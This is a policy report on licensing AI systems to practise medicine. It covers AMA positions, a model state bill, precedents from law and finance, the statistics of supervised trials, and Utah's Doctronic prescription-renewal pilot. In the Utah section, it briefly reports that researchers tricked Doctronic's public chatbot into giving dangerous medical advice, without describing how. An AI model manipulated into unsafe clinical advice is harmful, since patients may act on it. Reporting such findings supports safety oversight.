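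*AMA Adopts Policy Pushing Back on AI Creep in Medicine* (2026) describes the debate. Avani Patel, a Mississippi physician, said a program mistook a patient's hemoglobin level of 11.2 for the result of a different blood test and diagnosed diabetes. Her example shows why someone should check an AI's work, but one case can't show whether AI makes such mistakes more often than doctors do. Leanna Knight, a delegate from Rhode Island, opposed independent AI prescribers and feared that poorer communities would get "algorithmic care" while other patients saw physicians. LaTasha Seliby Perkins, speaking for the American Academy of Family Physicians, preferred further study to passing a resolution.

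The AMA's position has since become firmer, though not steadily. In August, Owens (2026) reported in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* that the AMA had insisted, in a new framework, on keeping doctors central to patient care. An October framework on AI agents seemed a little more open. Bruce (2026) described its four questions for guiding liability and licensure in *AMA: Agentic AI must earn clinical authority through evidence*. In November, the AMA announced a new policy under the headline "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". In a press release that month, it referred to "a clear line" between AI as a tool and the practice of medicine.

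Taken literally, the November headline doesn't exclude the Cicero Institute's bill, which would create a new type of license and wouldn't make anyone a physician. The June policy does conflict with the bill, because a fully autonomous service has no treating physician to direct it. Older AMA policy leaves slightly more room, requiring that a "qualified human", defined as a licensed physician who could provide the same service without AI, be able to override medical decisions made with AI, "with few exceptions". It also discusses who should be liable for autonomous systems, so the AMA has at least considered that they might exist.

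Keeping the license with the doctor makes the legal questions easy. She applies to her state board, and she can lose her license if she uses AI badly. But AI can then treat only as many patients as doctors have time to oversee. Bergman argues that tools for existing clinicians can't make up a shortage of tens of thousands of physicians. Knight's worry about second-class care is reasonable where a community could otherwise attract a doctor. It is weaker for Bergman's rural health center, where patients may otherwise wait several weeks.

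### Law and finance already regulate the firm

Other professions have had less trouble with this question because their regulators already supervised firms. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) authorizes law firms as well as individual solicitors. In May 2025 it announced that it had authorized Garfield AI, which it called the first law firm to provide its services through AI. Garfield helps small businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. Its software can draft a polite reminder, a formal demand and the documents for a claim.

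The firm applied for the authorization and holds it. Before granting it, the SRA asked how Garfield would check the quality of its work, protect confidential information, avoid conflicts of interest and control the risk of invented output. Garfield's system doesn't propose case law, where a language model could easily make up a case, and it can't take a step without the client's approval. The firm must carry the same minimum insurance as other firms, and named solicitors remain accountable for what the system produces.

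Garfield's solicitors therefore take on more responsibility than the medical director in the Cicero Institute's bill. If the software sends a defective claim, the regulator can hold a particular solicitor responsible as well as the firm. American states would struggle to copy this arrangement for law, because most don't let non-lawyers own part of a law firm. It is also a cautious precedent, because chasing small debts is narrow, repetitive work and the client sees each document before it is sent.

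American finance has a longer record with automated advice. A robo-adviser is an online service that asks customers about their finances and goals, then uses an algorithm to choose and manage their investments. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, a company that gives investment advice for payment generally has to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state, whether the advice comes from a person or a program. Betterment and Wealthfront, two of the best-known robo-advisers, registered with the SEC as companies, so nobody had to decide whether an algorithm could be an adviser.

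An SEC-registered company files a public form about its business, fees, conflicts of interest and disciplinary history. It must adopt written compliance policies, review them every year and appoint a chief compliance officer. In guidance published in 2017, the SEC's staff recommended that robo-advisers explain their algorithms' assumptions and limits to customers, and ask enough questions to give suitable advice. The staff also suggested testing the code before and after launch, checking that changes wouldn't harm customers' accounts, and overseeing any outside company that owned or managed the code.

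The SEC registers the company without requiring its algorithm to pass an examination, and the company may not claim that registration amounts to government approval. That may be acceptable for a diversified portfolio of index funds, where an adviser has relatively few ways to cause a disaster. A medical regulator would probably need evidence about the system as well as the company. Still, both precedents show that a regulator can hold an organization responsible for automated professional work without treating the software as a person.

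### Is it the same practitioner after an update?

Suppose a company offers an AI service that manages high blood pressure. It rents a general-purpose model from a large AI developer and adds a prompt, which is a set of instructions the model receives in every conversation. It also connects a program that checks for drug interactions. The state grants a license in March. In June the developer retires the model, and the company switches to its successor. In August an employee adds a line to the prompt telling the system to avoid unnecessary referrals. In October the company connects the system to a laboratory so it can order blood tests.

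Any of these changes could matter to patients. The new model might contain more medical knowledge but get some cases wrong that the old one handled well. Even a short line added to the prompt could lead the system to advise someone with chest pain to stay home. The laboratory connection may not change how the system assesses patients, but it lets the system do something new, which in licensing terms changes its scope of practice.

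A physician who reads a journal doesn't need a new license, but her knowledge changes gradually and she remembers her earlier mistakes. When a company moves an AI system to a new model, it does roughly what a hospital can't do with a physician, which is replace her overnight with a stranger who has the same name and license number. The system also has many copies, all of which can change on the same day.

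If the system holds the license, the regulator has to decide when it has become a different system. If every change required a new license, a company might hesitate to fix a dangerous fault because the fix would end its permission to operate. If the license instead covered every update released under the same product name, the original test results would soon be out of date. Bressman and colleagues propose retesting each system every year, which is a sensible minimum but could leave a new model untested for months. They would also let a board order changes to a system's model, which could result in a system the board had not tested.

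A regulator could compromise by requiring a review only after a significant change. The AMA's June policy takes a similar approach to the AI that insurers use to review treatment, calling for annual reviews and for audits after significant changes to the model, its training data or the clinical guidelines. Deciding what counts as significant is difficult, and the number of words or lines of code changed is a poor guide. The FDA's change control plans wouldn't help much in this example, because the supplier decided when to retire the model.

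Licensing the deployer avoids the question of whether an updated system is still the one that was licensed. The company remains the same legal entity after an update and is still responsible for the system, much as a hospital keeps its license when it hires new surgeons. The regulator can then focus on how the company handles changes, including whether it tests them properly, keeps records and can quickly return to the previous version.

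The Cicero Institute's bill does part of this. It limits a company's scope to acts that fit the technical specifications, training data and intended use the company submitted to the state. A new model or a laboratory connection could therefore put the blood pressure service outside its authorized scope without ending its license. The company would also have to keep an unalterable copy of each version, including its prompts, for two years so that an investigator could replay what happened to a particular patient.

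However, the bill exempts components that the company can't access from this requirement, and gives a general-purpose language model as its example. The saved copy of the blood pressure service would include the prompt but not the model. If the supplier had already retired the model, the investigator might be unable to replay the conversation. The bill also doesn't expressly require the company to notify the state before replacing a model. The company's annual performance report might reveal a decline, and the director could then suspend the license for "model drift", but by then the new model could have treated thousands of people.

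Even a better-drafted license for deployers would have drawbacks. A patient who knows that a company is licensed still knows little about the model advising her today. If ten companies rent the same model and one discovers a serious fault, the state could restrict that company while the other nine kept using the model. A regulator that licensed the model itself could stop all ten at once. A license for deployers also gives the state no direct authority over the model's developer, unless the developer also offers care.

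Aviation combines the two approaches. An American airline holds a certificate from the Federal Aviation Administration, and the operating specifications attached to it list the aircraft the airline may use. The airline needs the agency's approval to add a new type of aircraft, but it doesn't have to apply for a new certificate. A state could similarly license the deployer and attach a list of approved models, tasks and settings. If a fault appeared in one model, the state could strike that model from every deployer's list. Prompts would be harder to list because a company might edit them every week. The state would probably have to rely on the company's own testing of its prompts and inspect the records, much as the SEC does with a robo-adviser's code.

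## How would an AI system qualify for a scope of practice?

Before a state can put a model on a list of approved models and tasks, someone has to find out what the model can safely do. The main proposals borrow two requirements from medicine, an examination and then a period of supervised work.

In an interview with Penn LDI, Bergman said an AI system should have to score at least as high as the median recent human test-taker on all three steps of the United States Medical Licensing Examination (USMLE) and on any relevant specialty exam. It would then see a set number of patients in a clinic while human clinicians reviewed its cases. Bressman and colleagues would instead require minimum scores in the areas where the system will work, according to *FDA approval for AI isn't working* by CHLPI, a health law center at Harvard.

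### Current models on the medical examination

Models went from borderline to nearly perfect scores on the US medical licensing exam in about three years. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenEvidence AI scores 100% on USMLE*, ChatGPT scored at or close to the 60 percent passing mark in late 2022. GPT-4 later correctly answered 86 percent of 1,300 Step 1-style questions. In 2025 OpenEvidence, which makes an AI search tool for doctors, reported 97 percent for GPT-5 and 100 percent for its own system. The leading models have improved since, so they would probably all pass Bergman's first gate.

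Researchers usually test models on practice questions rather than the examination itself. *Capabilities of GPT-5 on Multimodal Medical Reasoning* (2025), for example, used official sample questions for each step. Published questions and their answers can end up in a model's training data, so a fair test would need unpublished ones. Finding the median score for Step 1 would also require the examiners' help, because they have reported its results only as pass or fail since 2022. A licensing office could solve both problems by having the examiners run the test.

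### Why a high score may predict less about a model

A written examination can't show whether a student will notice that a patient is struggling to breathe. Boards can accept this limit because everyone who takes the examination has also spent years in classrooms and on hospital wards, and students who know more medicine tend to be better at using it. There is much less reason to expect that link in an AI model, which can answer every question about heart failure without ever having dealt with a patient who has it.

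The questions also don't test whether the system can gather the relevant facts. Each one provides them in a paragraph, whereas a real patient may leave out an important symptom because she doesn't know it is important.

Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford measured this gap in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. They randomly assigned each person to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever they would normally use at home. Given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 percent, no better than the control group. The models' results on standard exam questions and with simulated patients did not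 predict these failures.

The participants were acting out someone else's illness, and the models dated from 2024. A system designed to lead the conversation may do much better. In 2026, Google researchers and doctors at a Boston hospital reported a study in which AMIE, a medical chatbot, interviewed 100 adults before their urgent care appointments. Its list of possible diagnoses included the final diagnosis in 90 percent of cases, and the clinicians watching the conversations never had to stop one. But the patients' own doctors then saw them and decided on treatment, and the study had no control group.

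In the largest of these studies, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues followed 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an AI program that checked their decisions as they worked. Doctors who graded a sample of the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors in the group with AI. Patients in that group weren't clearly more likely to report feeling better. Since the clinicians could reject the program's suggestions, the trial can't show how the AI would perform alone.

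An AI system can also perform worse in a working clinic than on test images. *Evaluating commercial multimodal AI for diabetic eye screening* tested general-purpose models on retinal images but not in the clinical workflow, where less experienced staff may operate the camera. According to the paper, its results are therefore probably too favorable.

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* is more optimistic, listing five mental tasks at which AI already rivals or outperforms physicians, starting with getting the relevant information out of a patient. The Oxford results don't refute this, because the people in that trial decided what to tell the model. But those results do suggest that an exam for a patient-facing system should use real people who describe their symptoms badly. Such an exam would be slower and more expensive than the USMLE, but some leading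 models might fail it.

### Is supervised deployment like a residency?

A medical resident starts under close supervision and gets more independence as her supervisors come to trust her. They hear her reason through cases and expect her to remember her mistakes. An AI model may repeat a mistake with the next patient until the developer changes the model, and the clinic is then testing a different version from the one that made the mistake.

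If clinicians correct the system's advice before it reaches the patient, the patients' results reflect the work of both the system and the clinicians. Southwick (2026), in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, reports that Emanuel, one of Bergman's coauthors, thinks human oversight could make results worse as models become more accurate. Whether or not he is right, the clinic should save the system's first answer and have someone grade it separately.

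Bergman doesn't specify a number for the "set patient volume" in the interview, but simple statistics give an idea of how large it would have to be.

### How many clean cases are enough?

Suppose a system makes a serious error in a proportion *p* of its cases. If the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no serious errors in *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. When none are seen, the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

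After 3,000 cases without a serious error, a regulator can be 95 percent confident that the serious error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The AMIE study had only 100 patients, so although none of its conversations had to be stopped, the true rate of conversations that need stopping could still be 3 percent. Showing a serious error rate below 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 cases without a serious error.

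At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a service with a million encounters a year would still make 1,000 serious errors. That alone isn't a reason to refuse the license, since 250 doctors with the same error rate who each saw 4,000 patients a year would make just as many. But a board would rarely learn about all of those doctors' errors together, while it could see the AI system's total in the company's logs.

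A rule that allowed no serious errors would also reject many good systems. A system with a true error rate of 1 in 3,000, a third of the maximum allowed, would have only a 37 percent chance of getting through 3,000 cases without a serious error. A more sensible rule would let the trial continue after an error but require more cases. With one serious error, the system would need about 4,700 cases in total to show the same 1 in 1,000 rate.

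The calculation assumes the reviewers catch every serious error. If they catch only half, the clinic needs twice as many cases. Some errors, such as a missed cancer, may not be apparent for months, so a reviewer who reads the record the same day could easily overlook them.

### Updates and cases that resemble each other

A rural clinic whose AI system handles 30 patients a day would need 100 days to collect the 3,000 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below about 1 in 1,000. If the developer updates the model every 30 days and each update restarts the count, no version gets past 900 cases. Even if all 900 are error-free, they show only that the rate is below about 1 in 300. The clinic could run the trial for ten years without showing a rate below 1 in 1,000 for the model in use.

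Ten similar clinics could pool their results and reach 3,000 cases in ten days. That conflicts somewhat with Bergman's idea of licensing a system for one setting, since local testing is meant to account for differences between clinics. The developer could also rerun old cases on the new version. This works well for scans, but in a conversation the new version may ask a different question, and nobody knows how the patient would have answered. An FDA change control plan could specify such tests in advance but wouldn't supply the cases they need.

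Cases are also rarely independent. Patients at the same clinic tend to have similar illnesses, speak the same languages and see the same staff. Statisticians allow for this by dividing the number of cases by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases from each clinic and *r* is the correlation between outcomes within a clinic. If 30 clinics contribute 100 cases each and *r* is 0.05, the divisor is 5.95. The 3,000 cases are then equivalent to only about 500 independent ones, and the upper bound rises to roughly 1 in 170. The true correlation could be smaller, but a trial without errors can't be used to estimate it.

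Adding more cases of the same kind to a trial doesn't show how the model handles patients the trial never included. Suppose 1 patient in 2,000 takes a combination of drugs that the model always mishandles. A trial of 3,000 patients has a 22 percent chance of including no such patients. In a service with a million patients, the same mistake would affect about 500 people. A regulator should therefore also look for rare, dangerous cases and deliberately test the model on them.

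### Function, population and autonomy

A trial only supports a license for the kind of work it tested. Bressman and colleagues would define that work by function, patient population and degree of autonomy, much as states define a clinician's scope, with guidance on how much a clinician must oversee each function. The blood pressure service, for example, might be licensed to adjust doses of three named drugs for adults who aren't pregnant and don't have kidney disease, with a clinician approving every increase. This scope is much narrower than a physician's.

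The AMA's October framework uses "licensure" in a similarly limited sense. According to Nonalgorithmic's health-policy blog article *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026), a footnote defines the term as authorization for an AI system to work in a defined clinical capacity, not a license to practice medicine.

The degree of autonomy is the hardest of the three to define. The Cicero Institute's bill calls a system "supervised" if it can act on its own while a licensed human keeps the ability to intervene. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a stricter draft law that Utah officials posted in November 2026. Under the draft, a clinician must evaluate the specific output before it reaches the patient. Letting the output go ahead unless the clinician stops it doesn't count as meaningful review. The same system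 could therefore be supervised under the Cicero Institute's bill and autonomous under Utah's draft.

### The AI Clinical Services Act's grid

The Cicero Institute's bill, the AI Clinical Services Act, uses a grid of condition types and AI roles to decide which services need a license. Informational AI provides facts without suggesting any clinical action. Advisory AI analyzes one patient's data and suggests diagnoses or treatments, but the clinician or patient decides what to do. The other two roles cover systems that can act, with or without human supervision.

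| Condition | Informational | Advisory | Supervised autonomous | Fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Exempt | Exempt | Exempt, unless it orders drugs, tests or devices | License |
| Chronic or non-critical | Exempt | Exempt | License | License |
| Critical or time-sensitive | Exempt | License, if people rely on it in place of clinical judgment | License | License |

An app that suggests colon cancer screening based on a woman's age and family history is exempt because it is advisory and preventive. If the app ordered the test itself under a doctor's supervision, the company would need a license.

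The blood pressure service treats a chronic condition. The company needs a license for supervised work if the service changes doses while a clinician can intervene, or a license for fully autonomous work if no clinician supervises individual cases. Either license would let the service prescribe drugs other than controlled substances.

A service that talks to people with chest pain at night and decides whether to send them to an emergency room clearly needs a license, because it is fully autonomous and deals with a time-sensitive condition. A service that only suggested what the patient might do would be advisory. It would still need a license if people relied on it in place of a professional's judgment, as someone alone with chest pain at night probably would.

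The exemption for advice about chronic conditions is the weakest part of the grid. Advisory AI can advise patients directly, so a chatbot could recommend an insulin dose to a woman with stable diabetes and stay exempt by leaving the final decision to her. The bill treats her as able to judge the dose herself, but she may have asked because she can't. A company could avoid the state license by making its product suggest instead of act, even if most patients followed every suggestion. The FDA might still regulate the product as a device.

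### The provisional license

New applicants start with a provisional license that normally lasts at least two years. During that time, the director of the state licensing agency can limit the service to certain counties, conditions or numbers of patients. The director can also require physicians to review a set number of cases before the system works on its own.

The caps have large exceptions. A company can exceed its limits on location and patient numbers for anyone who gives informed consent and has a physician's referral or attestation that she is in a "high-need" group. These groups include residents of areas short of health professionals, people with severe or multiple chronic conditions, and people who can't see a suitable clinician soon enough. They may gain the most from an AI service, but they include some of the patients an error would hurt most. Limits on what the system may treat,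 and any required physician review, would still apply.

To get a full license, the company has to show that its system performs at least as well as a reasonably prudent human provider in the same specialty and meets published safety benchmarks. The bill mentions false positive rates, results for different groups of patients and outcomes in practice, but it does not specify a number of cases. Choosing the thresholds would be difficult. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asks whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy would be good enough for a program that detects sepsis, and says nobody knows (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

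A director might not be able to require 3,000 clean cases. Any general benchmark that creates a "new material barrier" to entering the market needs the votes of two-thirds of the advisory board, so four of its nine members could block it. The director would also need substantial evidence of a risk to patients, which may not exist for a new kind of system until after the trial, and would have to show that the benchmark was the least restrictive way to address that risk.

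A company can also get a full license in less than two years. The director can convert a provisional license early if the system has clearly met the benchmarks, with no minimum number of months or patients. A company with an unrestricted license from another state can skip the provisional period unless the director finds that state's rules materially less protective or another exception applies. If many states passed the bill, companies would have a reason to qualify first in the state with the easiest test.

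The deadlines favor the applicant too. The director has 30 days to say whether an application is complete. The limit for a decision is 90 days, which an ethics board's review of the research can extend to 120. If the director misses that limit and the company gets its automatic 90-day license, a service that saw 1,000 patients a day could treat 90,000 people before the license ran out. At a rate of one serious error per 1,000 patients, it would make about 90 serious errors. The director could still restrict the service or end the license early by denying the application.

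The state could protect applicants from delay without allowing treatment to begin, for example by refunding the fee or letting them go to court for a decision.

### Can anyone hold a general model to its scope?

If the blood pressure service gets its license, it will still run on a general-purpose model that could answer a question about a child's fever or a lump in someone's breast. The bill limits scope partly by training data, but that won't exclude much, since a general model's training data probably covers every branch of medicine. The limit will therefore depend mostly on the company's own description of the intended use.

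Limits on actions are fairly easy to enforce. The company can route the model's pharmacy orders through ordinary software that rejects any order for a drug other than the three approved ones. The same software could check a patient's age and pregnancy status in her medical record before the service accepts her. An inspector could test these controls without understanding how the model works.

Advice is harder to control because the model's words are the treatment. The company can instruct the model to refuse topics outside its scope and use a second program to screen its answers, but users may get around both safeguards, sometimes by accident. For example, a patient might ask whether her blood pressure is causing her headaches, which is within the scope, and then move outside it by adding that one side of her face has gone numb.

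A flat refusal would be dangerous in that case. The service needs to recognize that she may be having a stroke and tell her to call an ambulance, even though it has no license to treat strokes. Bergman would have the system hand serious or out-of-scope cases to a human. The Cicero Institute's bill counts a failure to escalate care as a reportable event if it causes serious harm or a serious risk of it. The bill also classifies a condition by what the service could reasonably have known at the time, so the company wouldn't break the rules just because apparent heartburn turned out to be a heart attack. Even a service with a narrow license therefore needs broad enough medical knowledge to spot emergencies, and the supervised trial must test for this.

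Regulators could check whether a licensed service stays within its scope by sending in test patients, much as Pennsylvania's investigator did with Emilie. Some would ask about unrelated illnesses and others would describe emergencies in vague terms. Utah's draft law would help by requiring hospitals to record which version of each tool they run, which patients they use it on and who may act on its output. An inspector could compare that record with the conversation logs. The 3/*n* rule applies here too, so a service that handled all 300 test conversations correctly could still be mishandling 1 in 100.

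## What happened when Utah let an AI system renew prescriptions?

Utah has run the closest thing yet to a trial of a narrow AI license. In October 2025 the state agreed to let Doctronic, a health technology startup, use an AI system to renew prescriptions for common long-term medicines. The agreement eventually allows the system to do this without a doctor, and Constantin (2026), in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, calls Utah the first state to let a chatbot do so. But seven months into the trial, a physician still had to approve every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. The trial has so far shown how often doctors agree with the system, but very little about how it performs alone.

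### What the state agreed to

Doctronic has run a free health chatbot since 2023 and offers video visits with human doctors for $39. Under Utah's ordinary rules, letting its AI renew prescriptions would have exposed the company to a charge of unlicensed practice. Utah avoided this with a regulatory sandbox, which relaxes specified rules for a time-limited, supervised trial. The legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the sandbox. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, it can relax a rule only if the head of the agency that enforces the rule also signs. For prescriptions, that agency is the Division of Professional Licensing.

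The office, the division and Doctronic signed a 12-month contract on October 23 and 24, 2025, and the state announced it on January 6, 2026. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which is the signed version despite its title. The division promised not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for the renewals the agreement covers. It also relaxed some telehealth rules, including the duty to keep a medical record and give the patient access to it.

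Under another clause, the division won't discipline a Doctronic physician merely for being the named prescriber on an AI renewal, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient. This is hard to reconcile with the office's FAQ, which says that licensing standards for the professionals responsible for these tools are "untouched". Every prescription carries a physician's name and license, but for Doctronic's renewals the state has suspended a threat of discipline that usually helps make doctors careful about signing.

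The agreement left other law in place, including privacy law and a patient's right to sue. Doctronic had to send the office monthly reports and couldn't advertise the arrangement without permission. Either the office or the company could end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

Utah could waive only its own rules. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes that federal law doesn't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. The trial therefore depends on the FDA continuing not to intervene, as well as on Utah's waiver.

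Companies in the sandbox must self-insure or carry malpractice insurance that covers errors by their AI. Doctronic says its policy is the first of its kind, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, told Marketplace that courts haven't yet decided whether such a company is responsible for mistakes the way a doctor who signs a prescription normally is.

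### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a man in rural Utah is running out of lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, and has no refills left. He opens a free Doctronic account. Before the system discusses his prescription, it must tell him that he is dealing with an AI, how the company will use his data, and how to complain to the state. An outside service, paid by Doctronic, then verifies his identity.

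The patient photographs his pill bottle or an old label. The software reads the drug and dose and checks that the name on the label matches his. It also queries Surescripts, a network that holds records of the prescriptions pharmacies have filled. If Surescripts shows a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a physician licensed in Utah.

Next, the system asks him what he takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether he has had side effects. It also asks about his allergies, his other drugs and supplements, any recent illness, and whether he has had the blood tests he was due. It then applies clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician. It is not allowed to change his dose or start him on a new drug, and he can ask for a human at any point.

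If a physician agrees with the recommendation, the prescription goes to the patient's pharmacy labeled as an AI renewal. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician if something looks wrong. After a limited number of renewals, the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

The interview depends heavily on what the patient knows and chooses to mention. A pharmacist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) pointed out that Doctronic's system, unlike a pharmacist, can't measure the blood pressure of someone asking for lisinopril. A doctor who renews the drug from her inbox can't measure it either, although she may have last month's reading in the patient's chart.

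### The drugs and the stages of review

The original list had about 190 drugs. It left out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the state, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Clinicians from outside the company reviewed the list before launch and had several riskier drugs removed. The remaining drugs still ranged from melatonin, vitamin C and allergy pills to antidepressants, birth control pills and apixaban, a blood thinner that can cause serious bleeding.

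Under the agreement, supervision would decrease in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to review each renewal before it went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the system could send renewals directly, and physicians would review all of them afterward. After that, physicians would review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month. By the 3/*n* rule, 250 renewals without a serious error would show only that the serious error rate was below about 1 in 83, and 1,250 without one would lower that limit to about 1 in 417.

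The agreement listed measures for judging progress, such as how often physicians agreed with the system, but it didn't set a passing score for any of them. The office later made advancement harder by requiring each group of medications to reach 250 filled prescriptions separately, and it must still approve the move to phase two. Under the old rule, a few hundred easy renewals of allergy pills could have helped apixaban advance. The original list has at least nine drug classes. If the office is using those as its groups, Doctronic will need at least 2,250 reviewed prescriptions before its whole list can leave phase one.

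### What the first five months showed

The state released results in May 2026. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports them and describes the sample as small. The system recommended renewal in 72 percent of cases, and the first physician reviewer agreed with 91 percent of those recommendations. When she wanted more information, a second physician reviewed the case. In total, 97 percent of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one of the two physicians.

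Out of 100 requests, the system would recommend renewing 72 and escalate the other 28 to a physician. The first physician to review the 72 recommendations would question six or seven, and about two would still lack approval after a second physician reviewed them. Physicians thought 69 percent of the escalations were right and the rest, about nine of the 28, were overly cautious.

The 97 percent figure is less impressive than it sounds because a second physician saw only the renewals that the first had questioned. The second review could therefore raise the approval rate but never lower it, and nobody checked the first physician's approvals for mistakes. A fairer test would also send a random sample of approved renewals to a second physician who didn't know the first one's answer. The physicians also relied on the information that the system had collected. If it failed to ask about a fainting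 spell, the reviewer might not have known to ask either.

The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians. The state has since started an independent review. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, an undated set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agree with the system about as often as they agree with each other. That would be a good result if the independent review confirms it.

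There is less evidence about actual harm. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* stated that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Doctronic had rated its system's disagreements with physicians on a published risk scale, and it rated none worse than "minor-to-moderate". One would hope for such results when a doctor checks every prescription.

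The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. Matt Pavelle, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that repeat use was "off the charts". Repeat use suggests that people find the service convenient, but not that they take their medicine more reliably.

His cofounder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases it had been too cautious about. That change may well help patients, but the May results would be weak evidence that the tuned system was safe.

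### The medical board asks the state to stop

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) signed a letter urging the state to suspend the program immediately. They argued that every refill calls for a fresh review of the dose, side effects and possible interactions, so it isn't a clerical task, and that a patient who keeps refilling without that review can spend years on an outdated treatment. They also objected that they learned of the agreement only after the system went live.

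The heads of the AI office and the licensing division declined the board's request the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that the program already met the standard of care because a physician was reviewing every renewal. They added that the system does the reassessment the board wanted, by asking about side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works.

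That is a good answer about phase one, but it does less to address the board's concern about phase three, when most renewals would reach the pharmacy without any doctor having looked at them. The board was comparing the AI with careful practice, but it should also be compared with a busy doctor who approves 30 refill requests at the end of the day.

Security was also a concern. In March, researchers announced that they had tricked Doctronic's chatbot into giving dangerous medical advice. Axios' *Utah medical licensing board urges state to suspend AI prescriptions* (2026) notes that the researchers used its public version and that the Utah system has some separate safeguards. The AI office concluded that those safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely.

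The two sides also disagreed about who should have decided. The board thought that medical professionals must review any such proposal before it takes effect. The officials replied that several had done so, and that their suggestions had led to many of the safeguards. The officials described the board's role as advisory and complained that its members had acted outside a public meeting, contrary to the purpose of the state's open-meetings law.

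The officials seem to be right about the law. The sandbox law lets the AI office make an agreement with the agency that regulates the activity, and neither needs the board's permission. But their reply didn't dispute that the board heard about the program late, and they had more than two months between signing the agreement and announcing it. In its proposal, Doctronic had presented the trial as a chance for the medical board to learn and promised to share results with it. The state had very little to lose by telling the board in November.

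Other groups soon took the board's side. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy organization, supported suspension in a letter on May 13. In a June letter to the board's chair, Carney and Tipton, writing for the American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals until independently validated evidence showed them to be safe and effective. This demand is narrower than the board's, because Doctronic could keep collecting data while doctors checked every case. It also fits the evidence better, because the risk to patients rises mainly when a renewal can go out before a doctor has seen it.

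### Should the system need the patient's medical record?

Critics had also complained that Doctronic could renew a prescription without seeing the patient's full medical record. Surescripts data shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not recent kidney tests, blood pressure readings or new diagnoses. For example, a woman taking an antidepressant might not mention that another doctor has since diagnosed her with bipolar disorder, which could make the drug a poor choice.

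The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated May 6, describes three possible responses. The state could require Doctronic to get the patient's record or arrange a telehealth visit before renewing, require the company to recommend these steps, or leave the rules unchanged. The office preferred the second option, under which Doctronic would have to encourage each patient to share a record or book a free visit, and write down the reason if the patient declined both.

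The office mainly argued that people already get renewals on limited information. A Utah pharmacist who has a patient's prescription on file can dispense an emergency refill without the doctor's approval. Telehealth doctors renew prescriptions for patients they have never met. A strict rule would also shut out many of the people the trial was meant to help, since by one estimate 22 percent of Utah adults have no primary care provider. The office also considered research linking about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicine as prescribed.

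The comparison with pharmacists is limited. An emergency refill covers a patient until he can reach his doctor, while Doctronic can renew a prescription for 90 days and then renew it again. The office conceded much of this, writing that the record is most informative in the treatment of chronic disease, which is what Doctronic does. The system also has the least information about people without a regular doctor, who stand to gain the most from it.

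The office justified the softer rule by saying that the drug list already excluded the drugs most sensitive to test results. Its recommendations in the same memo make that claim doubtful. The office wanted current laboratory results on file before Doctronic renewed apixaban and two similar drugs, and a blood test within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. The list also included levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors usually adjust by blood test.

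The memo recommended other safeguards for the riskier drugs. Before each renewal of a blood thinner, the system would have to ask about bleeding, recent decline in neurological function and planned surgery, and refer the case to a physician if any answer was worrying. The office also wanted to remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. It has since removed both flecainide and butalbital, a barbiturate in some headache pills. Butalbital's inclusion was surprising because the program was supposed to exclude addictive substances.

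The office also objected to Doctronic's terms of service, which said the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. It wanted the malpractice clause deleted and the cap lifted for AI renewals. The state's slides for the board list clearer liability terms among the changes to the trial.

### Which parts of licensing did the trial test?

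Utah tested a limited scope of practice more thoroughly than any other part of the licensing model. Doctronic's system can renew only a fixed list of drugs and can't change a dose, so its scope is much narrower than any physician's. The state could also adjust the scope as it learned more, and it removed flecainide without ending the whole program.

The phases resemble a residency, except that the supervisors worked for the company that wanted its system to advance. The state kept the final decision, but in the early months it relied on figures from Doctronic.

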